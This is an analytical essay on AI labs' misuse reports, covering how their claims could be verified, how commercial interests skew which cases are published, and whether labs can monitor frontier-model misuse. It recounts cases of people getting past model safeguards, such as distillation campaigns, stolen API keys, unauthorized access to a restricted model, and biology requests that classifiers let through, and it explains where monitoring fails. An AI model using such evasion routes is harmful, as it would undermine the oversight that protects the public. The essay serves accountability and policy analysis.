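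Preparing records for outside review can also help a company catch its own mistakes, whatever the reviewer concludes. Anthropic first looked for cases of Claude getting into real systems during tests by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and found three. In August 2026, while putting together transcripts for METR, its staff found a fourth in a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found no others as serious.

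### Access that labs could give

The easiest improvement would be to add a statement about redactions at the top of a threat report, written by a reviewer who had read the case file. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), produced with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. In a threat report, the reviewer could make a similar statement, covering the attribution and the claims about AI separately.

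Victims could check more, since they have their own records. A lab's log shows when the model issued a command, and the victim's server shows when it arrived. If several hundred commands line up to the second, the AI was operating inside that network, and neither party could easily have faked the match alone. The lab would have to show each victim only the commands aimed at that victim's systems, so that nobody else's secrets would leak. The victim could then confirm the match through an incident-response firm, without being named.

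For a figure such as the 80 to 90 per cent, a reviewer could take a random sample. The lab would first have to define an action, and what it means for a person to have directed one. The reviewer would then draw actions from the log at random and classify them. If 85 per cent of a sample of 400 turned out to be the AI's own, the margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400) ≈ 0.035

A random sample of 400 actions would give a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, enough to distinguish 85 per cent from 60. Classifying them might take a few days. The reviewer would have to draw the sample, because a lab could pick actions that gave the result it wanted. The reviewer would also need to know that the log was complete, and Anthropic's missing transcripts show how easily a log can be incomplete by accident. To rule out later editing, the lab could publish a hash of the log on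 the day it closed the accounts, though that wouldn't show that the log was accurate to begin with.

Even a perfect sample would measure only the work that passed through the lab's model. If GTG-1002's operators manually tested passwords that Claude had stolen, the evidence would be on their own computers, where a reviewer at Anthropic would not see it.

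## How commercial interests shape what is published

Companies pay for their own threat reports and choose which cases to include, so the reports together can give a skewed picture of who attacks whom even if every case is accurate. An outside reviewer who read every log behind a report could confirm that the case was real, but would learn much less about the cases the company left out.

### Who is missing from vendors' reports

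The best evidence that commercial interests shape what is published comes from security vendors' ordinary work, before AI labs began reporting misuse. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) examined 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, of which vendors wrote 629 and independent research centres wrote 71. The researchers recorded who the victims were, where they were, and which government, if any, each report blamed. They focused mainly on civil society, including activists, journalists and non-profit groups. Capable attackers target such people, but few of them can pay for protection.

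Only 82 of the 629 vendor reports (13 per cent) discussed attacks on civil society, and only 22 (4 per cent) made them the main subject. Eight tracked commercial spyware used against particular targets. Over the same period Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced spyware servers to 12 countries in 2012 and to 51 in 2018.

When vendors blamed a government for attacking civil society, it was nearly always a rival of the United States. China, Russia and Iran accounted for 35 of 40 such campaigns, compared with 6 of 17 in the independent reports. The other governments in the independent reports included Ethiopia, Mexico and several Gulf states.

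Maschmeyer and colleagues say the pattern arises because the reports are meant to advertise paid products. To make a good advertisement, an attack must be new in some way and have an important victim and a notorious attacker. A crude phishing email to a Tibetan activist meets none of these criteria. Citizen Lab estimated that one campaign against Tibetans had cost the attackers about $1,000, and no vendor reported on it. But the vendor Recorded Future wrote about the same group six months after Citizen Lab did, by which time the group's methods had improved.

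Vendors sometimes have evidence that civil society was targeted but do not report it. In 2018 Trend Micro described a group called Tropic Trooper as interested in government, healthcare, transport and high technology. Trend Micro's list of indicators included a domain with "tibetnews" in the name, which the company did not discuss. None of the five vendor reports on the group mentioned civil society. Civil society targets are also overlooked in the best-known intrusions. Maschmeyer (2018), in *Eliminating a Blind Spot*, noted that people remember the Aurora campaign of 2009 for the theft of Google's source code, and that its other main target was the Tibetan community.

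Nobody knows what share of all attacks hits civil society, so the study's figure of 13 per cent could in principle be too high. Data from the independent centres don't show the true share, because many of the centres exist to study attacks on civil society, a bias the researchers acknowledged. Deibert also directs Citizen Lab, which investigated all three of the paper's detailed cases. That doesn't make the counts wrong, and the dataset is public.

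A more serious difficulty is that the counts can't distinguish what vendors failed to see from what they chose not to publish. A vendor with no charities among its customers will write few reports about charities, whatever its marketing department wants. The researchers had only one formal interview with a threat analyst, and they wrote that their data could not establish the cause. Vendors could also publish selectively without a commercial motive, since an analyst who cared only about the respect of other analysts would also skip routine phishing emails.

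Paid reports hint that some of the gap arises at publication. In the subscription reports that Bouwman and colleagues examined, civil society ranked third among the victims. Those reports came from only two vendors, but if other vendors' reports are similar, customers read about attacks on activists that the public does not.

Maschmeyer and colleagues accused the firms of "omission rather than commission". They did not find that the firms had invented attacks or blamed the wrong governments.

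### Which governments a vendor will name

A threat intelligence firm sells protection against the threats it describes, so it benefits when they sound serious. It benefits less from naming the culprit if it also has customers in the culprit's country.

In February 2026 Palo Alto Networks, an American vendor, reported that a "state-aligned group that operates out of Asia" had broken into government and infrastructure organisations in 37 countries. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that a draft had linked the group to Beijing, and that executives had ordered the change because they feared retaliation against staff in China or clients elsewhere (story carried by Claims Journal, 2026). A month earlier, Reuters had reported that China had banned software from about 15 American and Israeli security companies, including Palo Alto. The company first told reporters that "attribution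 is irrelevant", then called any connection to the Chinese ban "speculative and false".

Two anonymous sources support the claim about the executives' motive, which has been denied. But the published report contained many clues about who was responsible, which is odd if the company had no view. It mentioned a time zone that includes China, and an interest in Czech government systems after the Czech president met the Dalai Lama. Tom Hegel of SentinelOne, a competing vendor, told Reuters that his firm linked similar activity to China. Readers could therefore infer a link to China, but a minister could not quote Palo Alto as stating one.

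In May, Palo Alto again did not name China when it described attacks that appeared to come from there, as SecurityWeek noted in *Palo Alto Zero-Day Exploited in Campaign Bearing Hallmarks of Chinese State Hacking*. The attackers had exploited a flaw in Palo Alto's firewalls, so the company was also reporting on a defect in its own product.

Palo Alto's caution departs from the pattern in the 2009–2018 data, where vendors named China more than any other country. American customers may reward a firm for naming China, while Chinese customers and officials can punish it. Thomas Rid, a historian of attribution at Johns Hopkins University, told Reuters that a firm must also consider the safety of its local staff. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so they have much less to lose there than Palo Alto, which has five Chinese offices.

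Labs define misuse by their own terms of service, so an agency of their home government that uses a model as its contract allows does not count as misusing it. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, complained that Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 condemned China for using AI in espionage, warfare and the control of minorities when the United States uses it for similar purposes. American agencies do not appear among the actors in the influence and surveillance chapters of Anthropic's September report. They may not have misused Claude, but a threat report would not normally cover an authorised use that critics found objectionable.

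### What a lab gains by reporting

An AI lab that publishes a case of misuse admits that its product helped the attacker. Security vendors seldom have to make such an admission, though Palo Alto did when it reported the flaw in its firewalls. The lab also shows that serious criminals find its product useful and that the lab caught them. *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, in The Stack, quotes Kostas T, one of the security consultants who criticised Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, as calling it "90% Flex 10% Value".

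Some published findings also help sell the publisher's products. In September Anthropic reported that Zhipu, a Chinese lab, had tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's best widely available model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, then moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model, whose safeguards its staff judged weaker. This account may well be accurate, and it concedes a weakness in Opus, but it also gives customers reason to believe that Anthropic's newest product is the safest and that a competitor's is less safe.

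In the same report's chapter on distillation, the threat actors are Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. It also found that Xiaomi had replayed user sessions containing names and contact details through Claude. Anthropic thought such practices probably broke privacy laws. Kimi's customers needed this information, which also gives them a good reason to buy from another company.

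Word choice also matters. Anthropic calls these campaigns "distillation attacks". *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026), a Reuters summary of the report, calls them "hacking attempts". That phrase has some basis, since the campaigns involved stolen keys and credit cards, but much of the activity consisted of sending ordinary requests from accounts opened under false names.

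Anthropic also lobbies on China. Its head of national security policy told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor in whether China caught up in AI (Chhabra, 2025). Tighter chip controls would hold back the companies discussed in the distillation chapter. Anthropic may sincerely believe these companies are dangerous, and it would benefit commercially if the government agreed, so we can't tell from its conduct which consideration matters more.

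### Platforms, and Google in every role

Platforms have more reason to say nothing. A social network earns money from activity, including fake activity until someone notices it. One Chinese operator, whose work reports OpenAI read, had planned to use Facebook's advertising tools to find new audiences. When a platform removes a network of fake accounts, it pays investigators, handles appeals and loses users. If it then publishes its findings, advertisers learn that some of the audience was fake, and nobody pays the platform for the information. OpenAI noted that X appeared to have independently suspended a group of accounts that OpenAI was examining, but OpenAI published the report on them.

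Platforms have nonetheless published findings that must have been awkward to disclose. In November 2022, Meta disclosed that it had removed a covert network with links to people associated with the American military, which is evidence against the view that companies expose only their government's enemies.

Google has all these interests at once. Frightening reports help it sell Mandiant's services, but misuse of Gemini and malicious apps or videos on its platforms embarrass it. When Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that AI had helped criminals write an exploit, and that the AI was probably not Gemini, both conclusions suited the company. Only Google could search Gemini's records, so the investigators with the best evidence of whether Gemini was involved worked for the company that would be most harmed if it was. However, Google has also published many cases of state hackers using Gemini,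 which it could have kept private.

### OpenAI's report on data centres

OpenAI's June 2026 report covered a subject close to the company's own business. OpenAI depends on enormous data centres, and many Americans oppose building them, partly because they expect their electricity bills to rise.

OpenAI banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Members of the first posed as ordinary Americans and had ChatGPT write comments and draw comic strips that blamed data centres for higher household bills. They posted these on X with links to genuine news stories about electricity prices. The operators of the second cluster attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and wanted cartoons that showed President Trump but not Xi Jinping.

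OpenAI called the debate over data centres legitimate and said the operators were exploiting concerns that people already had, although it would have been convenient for the company if the opposition had turned out to be a Chinese plot. Most of the posts it found drew little or no visible engagement, and it found no evidence that they had spread beyond the operation's own accounts. An operation with so little reach would be of little use to a company trying to discredit its opponents.

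Other evidence also makes the targeting plausible. In 2022 a Chinese propaganda network used fake accounts to attack Lynas, an Australian company that planned to process rare earths in Texas, and later targeted two other mining firms. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and Mandiant, neither of which had data centres to protect, documented the campaign.

OpenAI's emphasis is more open to criticism than its facts. It named the two clusters "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs", and wrote in its conclusion that influence operations had "come for AI". But the first cluster also tried to generate insults against Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li, and the second also produced large batches of comments that attacked Israel, repeated antisemitic tropes and harassed Chinese dissidents. An organisation that defends exiles could have used the same logs to write a report about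 the persecution of exiles. OpenAI gave no breakdown by subject, so readers can't tell which emphasis fits the logs better.

The part about OpenAI itself has the weakest evidence. According to the company, a group of X accounts had falsely claimed that ChatGPT leaked their data. None of them appeared to have posted text written by OpenAI's models, so the company couldn't use its special advantage, its chat logs, to identify them directly. OpenAI connected them to the tariff cluster because the two groups amplified the same posts, once within a few hours of each other, and it described the link only as likely. Outsiders could investigate whether the accounts were fake, but only OpenAI can really know whether any user data leaked, and it denied the leak without showing how it had checked.

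OpenAI opened the report by describing its mission to build "democratic AI" and stop authoritarian regimes from misusing the technology. A team with that mission will probably scrutinize China more closely than it would an American lobbying firm doing similar work for an electricity company.

### A case that embarrassed an investor

Anthropic published one of its September cases despite having a good commercial reason to leave it out. In that case, it attributed an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood, the Islamist movement founded in Egypt, to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence.

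MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund according to The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion*, co-led that investment round in February 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced at the time. GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, also listed MGX among the significant investors in the next round, in May. In June, three months before Anthropic published this case, Biddle wrote that the company seldom acknowledged being part-owned by Abu Dhabi while it warned the world about authoritarian AI.

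The operator ran fake influencer accounts and set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss non-profit. According to Anthropic, the operator also profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists, and compiled files on UN experts who had criticised the Emirates over the war in Sudan. The UN's fact-finding mission had reported the previous week that intermediaries in countries including the UAE had helped supply the Rapid Support Forces, one side in that war. The Emirati government denies supporting the force, according to Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026).

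This case is good evidence that Anthropic does not simply protect its investors. It is weaker evidence of the company's usual practice, because one published case can't show how many similar ones, if any, it withheld. Anthropic's investors also have differing interests. The Qatar Investment Authority took part in the February funding round, and the Emirates have long accused Qatar of supporting the Muslim Brotherhood. There is no sign that either investor influenced the report, and Anthropic did not mention the investments in its account of the case.

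The rest of the influence chapter points the same way. Of its nine cases, three served the Russian or Iranian state. The others involved a French advertising agency, a Turkish technology company, a Kenyan operator, a supporter of a Bangladeshi party, an exiled Iranian opposition group and the UAE. The one-third share serving Russia or Iran is close to the 6 in 17 that Maschmeyer and colleagues counted in independent reports, and far from the 88 per cent in vendors' reports. The comparison is rough because they were counting attacks on civil society, but one would not expect so low a share from a company that named only Washington's enemies.

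The surveillance chapter looks more like the vendors' reports, because most of its cases came from China or Iran. But it is largely about dissidents, religious minorities and exiles, victims the vendors tended to leave out. It also covers S2T, a commercial spyware company that appears to be Israeli and Singaporean, and the system built for Mali's intelligence service.

The lean towards China and Iran has an innocent explanation. Anthropic doesn't serve either country, and it can demand proof of identity from accounts that seem to be there. Users in those countries break the rules just by using the service, which makes their cases easier to find and their bans easier to justify. Anthropic could identify an abusive police department in a country it does serve only from what the department asked.

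### What disclosure costs

Coverage of Anthropic's September report was unflattering. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, listed five ways Claude had been "exploited for war, spying and repression", beginning with help for an Iran-linked operation to target American naval forces. Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) presented the cases as adding to growing worries about AI. Anthropic itself had disclosed many unflattering details to journalists, including that Claude's safeguards had let through many of an Iranian unit's requests for surveillance tools.

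Bad publicity does not necessarily cost a company much money. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, according to a headline cited in Chhabra's testimony. Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign that November, and three months later investors valued it at $380 billion. Demand for its coding products explains the rise better than its investigators' reports do, but there is little sign that the disclosure drove customers away, and it may have reassured some of them.

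Government attention is a more tangible drawback. After the GTG-1002 report, the House Homeland Security Committee invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, according to the Washington Examiner's *House committee invites Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). It also invited the head of Google Cloud. A lab's disclosure can therefore bring scrutiny on companies that had no part in the case, and they may resent it.

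### The charge of regulatory capture

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, after Senator Chris Murphy responded to the GTG-1002 report by calling for tougher AI rules. LeCun told Murphy that he was being played, and that companies were frightening people with "dubious studies so that open-source models are regulated out of existence", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of a capture strategy based on "fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

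LeCun was right that such reports influence politicians. Within three weeks, Senators Hassan, a Democrat, and Ernst, a Republican, wrote to the White House's cyber director (Hassan and Ernst, 2025). They repeated Anthropic's overstated line about the attack's autonomy and attributed it to Anthropic, but their summary did not mention the decisions that people had made during the attack.

LeCun's accusation that the aim was to destroy open models is harder to sustain. GTG-1002 used Claude, a closed model, as did nearly everyone else in Anthropic's reports, because a lab has logs only for its own models. A legislator who read only threat reports might conclude that closed models were the dangerous ones. LeCun also had a commercial interest, as an employee of a company that had built its AI strategy on giving models away, so if such an interest were enough to dismiss a claim, his would have to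 be dismissed too.

LeCun's charge fits the September 2026 chapter on distillation better than the report he was attacking. Several of the Chinese labs that Anthropic accused in that chapter release open-weight models. Anthropic argued that its safeguards don't carry over to copies of Claude, which is a reason to restrict those labs and perhaps their models. The argument is probably correct, but it is also the one LeCun had predicted the company would want to make.

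The rules passed so far don't look much like regulatory capture. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, applies to developers of very large models, including Anthropic, and exempts nearly all smaller developers. In June 2026, fear of misuse led the Trump administration to move to restrict access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking it to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). A company hoping regulators would protect it would hardly have planned that, but Anthropic could still have sought such protection and failed to get it.

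Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, whose company sells Claude through its cloud service, had raised concerns with the government. In June, Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness in its safeguards, according to Lawfare. The security leaders' letter suggests that Anthropic may have been right to object. But Anthropic, which publishes long accounts of how criminals misuse its models, was much more skeptical of the evidence when sales of its best products were at stake. By September it was again describing Fable as generally available.

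Biddle's criticism is the opposite of LeCun's, arguing that AI companies use the race with China to fight regulation. Both could be partly right if Anthropic wants strict rules for Chinese labs and light ones for itself. Testing that requires comparing the bills it has supported with those it has opposed, because its threat reports would look much the same either way.

### True cases, skewed selection

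A firm's motive to exaggerate is a reason to check the cases it publishes, and the checks are the same for any publisher. One check is whether a domain named in the report appears in a victim's logs. Selective publication is harder to detect because every published case can pass these checks.

Suppose a lab finds 100 operations in a year, 30 run from China, Russia or Iran and 70 from elsewhere. It publishes half of the first group and a tenth of the second, perhaps because journalists are more interested in China than in Paraguay. Readers see 15 cases from the three countries and 7 from everywhere else. Even if all 22 accounts are accurate, the three countries appear to be responsible for 68 per cent of misuse, when they account for 30 per cent of the operations the lab found.

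A reader could correct this with a single additional number, which is how much likelier the lab is to publish one sort of case than the other. Here it is five times likelier, so:

15/7 ÷ 5 = 3/7

That restores the true ratio of 30 to 70. No lab publishes such a number, and labs may not know their own, because staff seldom record why they drop a dull case.

Maschmeyer and colleagues could detect the vendors' bias because people with different interests had also published reports. Some of those reports came from Citizen Lab, which examined the phones and emails of dissidents who asked for help. An outside group can do the same for victims of AI-assisted attacks, and will sometimes find signs that a model was involved. But it can't collect the prompts, because only the attacker and the AI lab have them.

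## Whether these firms could monitor misuse of frontier models

A company can publish good threat reports without monitoring misuse in any strong sense. Monitoring frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) would mean that if someone used one for something grave, a person able to stop it would probably find out in time. That takes at least six things:

- sight of how people use the most capable models, including those that labs give only to selected customers or keep for their own staff
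- sight of how people use capable open-weight models
- detection that works for rare, grave misuse as well as for scams and click farms
- warnings that arrive before the harm does
- somebody independent of the model's seller to check the findings
- somebody with the power to act on them

Labs come close to meeting the first requirement for the models they sell openly. They meet none of the others reliably.

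### What a finding of no misuse proves

The cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only one involving Fable was Zhipu's abandoned attempt to distil the model's hacking skills. None involved Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations.

Anthropic picked the published cases for their novelty, so its statement about them is weak evidence about the cases it left out. It made a stronger claim in two chapters, saying it had found no malicious hacking activity on Fable or Mythos and had seen no attempts to distil Mythos. For fraud, propaganda and surveillance, it made only the statement about the published cases.

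Even the stronger claim depends on how much Anthropic would have noticed. Suppose a lab detects a share d of the misuse of a model, and that it catches or misses each case independently. If there were k cases, the chance of finding none would be:

(1 − d)^k

The table gives the largest number of cases that would still leave at least a 5 per cent chance of finding none.

| Share of cases the lab detects | Cases that could have gone unseen |
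|---|---|
| 5% | 58 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 1 |

If a firm finds no cases of misuse, there probably aren't hundreds, but there could still be a handful even if its detection is quite good. Missing a handful is acceptable for romance scams but not for biological weapons.

There are reasons to think Anthropic's share is high for these models. Mythos went to a short list of organisations, which are easier to watch than millions of subscribers. Fable's safeguards also seem to have pushed people towards other models, as happened with Zhipu. A scientist working on bird flu did all the work on Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers blocked the subject on stronger ones.

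The main reason to doubt a lab's count of misuse is that the same classifier often both blocks requests and alerts investigators. Someone who evades it may therefore also go unnoticed, and better-disguised misuse is less likely to be counted. Attackers also had little time to use these models, because Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, more than four months into the period its September report covers, and a government order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for more than two weeks in June.

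### Outsiders who reached Mythos, and a criminal who tried

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos the day Anthropic announced it and were still using it regularly two weeks later. They reportedly did not use it for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026) and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems (Tech Brew, *random discord group got anthropic mythos before cisa*, 2026).

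It isn't clear whether Anthropic knew about the group before Bloomberg asked. The episode fell within the period of the September report, which contains no Mythos case, so Anthropic either did not count it as misuse or did not think it notable enough to include. Leaving it out is defensible if the users did nothing harmful, but it means that "no misuse" did not rule out two weeks of regular use by people who should not have had the model.

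GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. The criminal then broke into an AI vendor's testing system, stole the vendor's API keys for several labs' models, and attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The stated goal was a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic said that every attempt failed and that nobody had broken into its systems.

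Anthropic could probably describe the plan in such detail because the criminal used Claude to carry it out. A thief who relied on another company's model would have left far less evidence in Anthropic's logs. Both episodes involved access through outside companies, where a lab can see the least. A user who comes in through a supplier or tester with legitimate access may look like one of that company's employees.

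Theft of the model itself would be worse, because a government that copied the weights could run the model on its own computers, where the lab could not see how it was used. Security reviews placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three on a five-level scale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*. The September report covers only misuse by outsiders, not by a lab's own staff.

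### Open-weight models

Labs can't monitor open-weight models that people run privately, and monitoring hosted models may encourage people to switch to them. One Chinese developer of software for attacking air defences ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. The virology platform that Anthropic uncovered used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

Meserole told Congress that safeguards don't carry over to distilled copies, so when companies release such copies openly, criminals of all kinds can freely use the copied abilities. If so, an ability that labs can now monitor on their own services may later be available where nobody can monitor it. Close monitoring of frontier models would then provide a period of warning but not lasting control.

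### How Anthropic found and judged its biological cases

Grave misuse is rare, so the earlier calculation about false alarms applies fully, and each missed case could have very serious consequences. The five biological cases in Anthropic's September report are the best public evidence on how detection of such misuse works. Anthropic believes that no private company had published such evidence before.

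Only one of the investigations whose origins Anthropic explained, the one into the chikungunya grant application, began when a classifier blocked a request. In the orthopoxvirus case, the account had a randomly generated email address, and its operators logged in through proxies also used by an account farm that Anthropic had already banned. The classifier let the request through because the knowledge requested can also be used to make a virus weaker. It also let through most of the work in the two toxin cases. Anthropic did not explain how it first noticed the bird flu researcher.

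The judgements were based on the subject, the institution and signs of concealment. The bird flu work looked serious partly because labels in the data suggested that the group had physical samples. In one toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the identity of the substances vague in progress reports.

Some of the concealment is weak evidence of harmful intent. All five cases involved people who had evaded Anthropic's ban on users in their region, and anyone who does that has to disguise their location, whatever their work. The ban less easily explains the vague progress reports. Anthropic pointed out that even if the scientists meant no harm, their own beliefs about the work may not settle whether it was harmless. Thousands of people in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

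The regional ban helped Anthropic, but it would not help against a dangerous researcher at a university in a country that Anthropic serves, who would need no proxy, false email address or reseller. Anthropic would have only the subject matter to judge by, and in three of the five cases the classifier mostly let that through. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer the most advanced biological help only to users whose legitimacy it had checked, and only if it retained enough data to spot misuse. Anthropic is probably right, and in saying so it admits that monitoring conversations isn't enough.

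In the first case, detection was good but the research continued. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the virology platform's accounts and warned other labs and government authorities. The bans soon failed, and Claude helped edit the chikungunya project's results, from which Anthropic inferred that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal.

### Weeks to detect, months to publish

The public learns about misuse slowly. These dates can only be compared roughly, because some companies count from when they detected the misuse, some from when they disrupted it and some from when it took place.

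| Publication | What it covered | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on GTG-1002, 13 November 2025 | Activity it detected in mid-September 2025 | About two months |
| Google's tracker, 12 February 2026 | Activity from October to December 2025 | Six weeks to four and a half months |
| Google's tracker, 8 September 2026 | An intrusion between April and June 2026 | Ten weeks to more than five months |
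| Anthropic's report, 10 September 2026 | Cases it disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026 | Under two weeks to about nine months |

In Google Threat Intelligence Group's September tracker, *From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026), the credential thief needed under six hours, as CyberInsider also reported. The intrusion in the same issue took at least ten weeks, about 280 times as long.

That comparison is a little unfair, because publication is the slowest channel and victims don't usually depend on it. Before publishing anything, Anthropic warned the organisations that GTG-1002 had attacked. A classifier can block a request in seconds, and a tip between labs might take a day. Publishing immediately could also alert an actor whom investigators were still following. Legislators and researchers can tolerate a delay of a few months.

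The time before a lab notices misuse is more worrying. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen key for about three weeks, and the forum users had access to Mythos for at least two weeks. Another user of a reseller's relay needed only about an hour to produce the orthopoxvirus application with Claude. When misuse takes only hours, a lab must either block it as it happens or hope that the harm takes much longer than the conversation. Biological work does take longer, since someone still has to do the experiments, but data theft does not.

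### Who checks, and who can act

A finding that nobody misused Anthropic's best models also helps sell those models, and only Anthropic's employees could check it. METR's published reviews of the company don't test whether customers misuse its models.

The government was not in a strong position to monitor misuse either. Tech Brew reported that the forum users had access to Mythos before CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, did. An agency will have trouble judging what criminals could do with a model it can't use.

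The American government, though, can restrict access to frontier models. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic disputed the evidence, saying that a demonstration had found only a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. By 1 July, the White House had cleared both models after a cyber review (Ticong, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*, 2026).

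The government may have known something that justified the order, but it published no evidence. The order also shows that the available powers are poorly suited to dealing with misuse. A lab can close an account, but the owner may be back within days. The government can shut off a model, but that also cuts off legitimate users, such as a hospital using it to find its own security flaws. Ordinary police work is a middle option, but it depends on evidence reaching an agency that wants the case and has jurisdiction over the suspect, and there may be no such agency if the suspect is a virologist at a foreign military institute.

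The Frontier Model Forum warned in May that requiring companies to report incidents doesn't create the capacity to respond to them. The forum represents companies that would have to report, but its point seems right.

### What banks and airlines do

Two older systems deal with similar problems. Since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks have had to keep certain records about their customers, and they must now also report suspicious transactions to the government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the other system, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration so that people can report aviation mistakes confidentially.

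| | Banks | Aviation | AI labs, for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Banks must | Staff may | Labs may, with few exceptions |
| About whom | Customers | Mostly themselves and colleagues | Customers and intruders |
| Who analyses | A Treasury bureau, and police who search its records | NASA, which doesn't punish anyone | Mostly the lab itself |
| What protects the reporter | Immunity from lawsuits over the report | Confidentiality, and usually no penalty for an unintentional violation | A 2015 law, for evidence about hacking |

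The system banks use to report suspicious activity resembles what AI labs would need, since banks also watch millions of mostly innocent customers for a few criminals. Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* describes follow-up reports, which a bank can file on related activity after its first report. These reports let investigators follow a case over time, so they would suit actors who return after a ban.

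Banking also shows that a broad reporting duty can produce many reports of little use. Banks filed about 4.7 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Zyphe, a company that sells identity checks. The American Bankers Association says that 25 to 50 per cent of such reports concern structuring, which means splitting up cash transactions to stay below a reporting threshold, and that these are of little use to the police. Unit21's *what 111 industry voices told fincen about the future of aml* includes the association's comment. On those figures, between 1.2 million and 2.4 million reports a year achieve very little. The association's members pay to write the reports, so its estimate may be too high.

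Banks have a reason to file too many reports, because a regulator can fine them for failing to file one but rarely objects to a pointless one. An AI lab with the same duty and penalties would also report too much, including conversations with chemistry students, security testers and novelists. Officials would then receive many innocent people's conversations.

Aviation avoids this by making such reports voluntary. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025), a paper on AI in finance, associates the scheme with a 95 per cent fall in commercial aviation deaths over two decades. Aircraft, training and cockpit warnings also improved over that period, so the scheme's share of the fall is unknown. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that unless airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate, operators suppress reports or regulators politicise them. In AI misuse, the lab is both the operator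 and the investigator, and the government that would receive its reports has recently shown that it can switch off the lab's products.

The aviation model is limited here because pilots report their own mistakes and don't want to crash, while a spy wants the operation to succeed and won't report it. Removing names from an aviation report also loses little, because the lesson is about the runway or the checklist, but a misuse report is useless to other labs without the actor's accounts and addresses.

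Something like the bank system, made much narrower, could therefore carry reports on dangerous customers, while a scheme like the one in aviation could carry reports on labs' own failures, such as an intruder they missed for a month, a classifier that failed to block harmful content, or a log they discovered they did not have. Labs have little reason to volunteer these failures today, because a competitor with the same weakness would want to know about them.

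### A duty to report without a duty to look

American law on child sexual abuse material offers another approach. Online services must report such material to a national centre when they find it, but they don't have to search for it. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, de Mello Barreto (2025) explains that the lack of a duty to search has helped the law survive in court. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government. A company that chooses to search its own users' data is generally not acting for the government, but it could be if the law required the search.

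A drawback of a reporting duty is that a company can avoid having to report misuse by not looking for it. AI labs could do this by moving more customers to zero data retention or to models that run on customers' own devices, and they could justify the move because many customers want it. A badly designed duty could therefore leave the public with less evidence of misuse than the current voluntary arrangement provides.

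An alternative is to require labs to keep certain records, as banks do. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act partly because the government needed legal process to see the records and because the law covered particular kinds of transaction. But people tell chatbots things they would never tell a bank, and de Mello Barreto expects courts to demand stronger protections. The article suggests limiting automated scanning to a few predefined dangers, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, deleting data after a set time, and barring the police from using it for anything else. Such a rule would leave out most of the misuse that labs now report publicly, which is an advantage for a legal duty.

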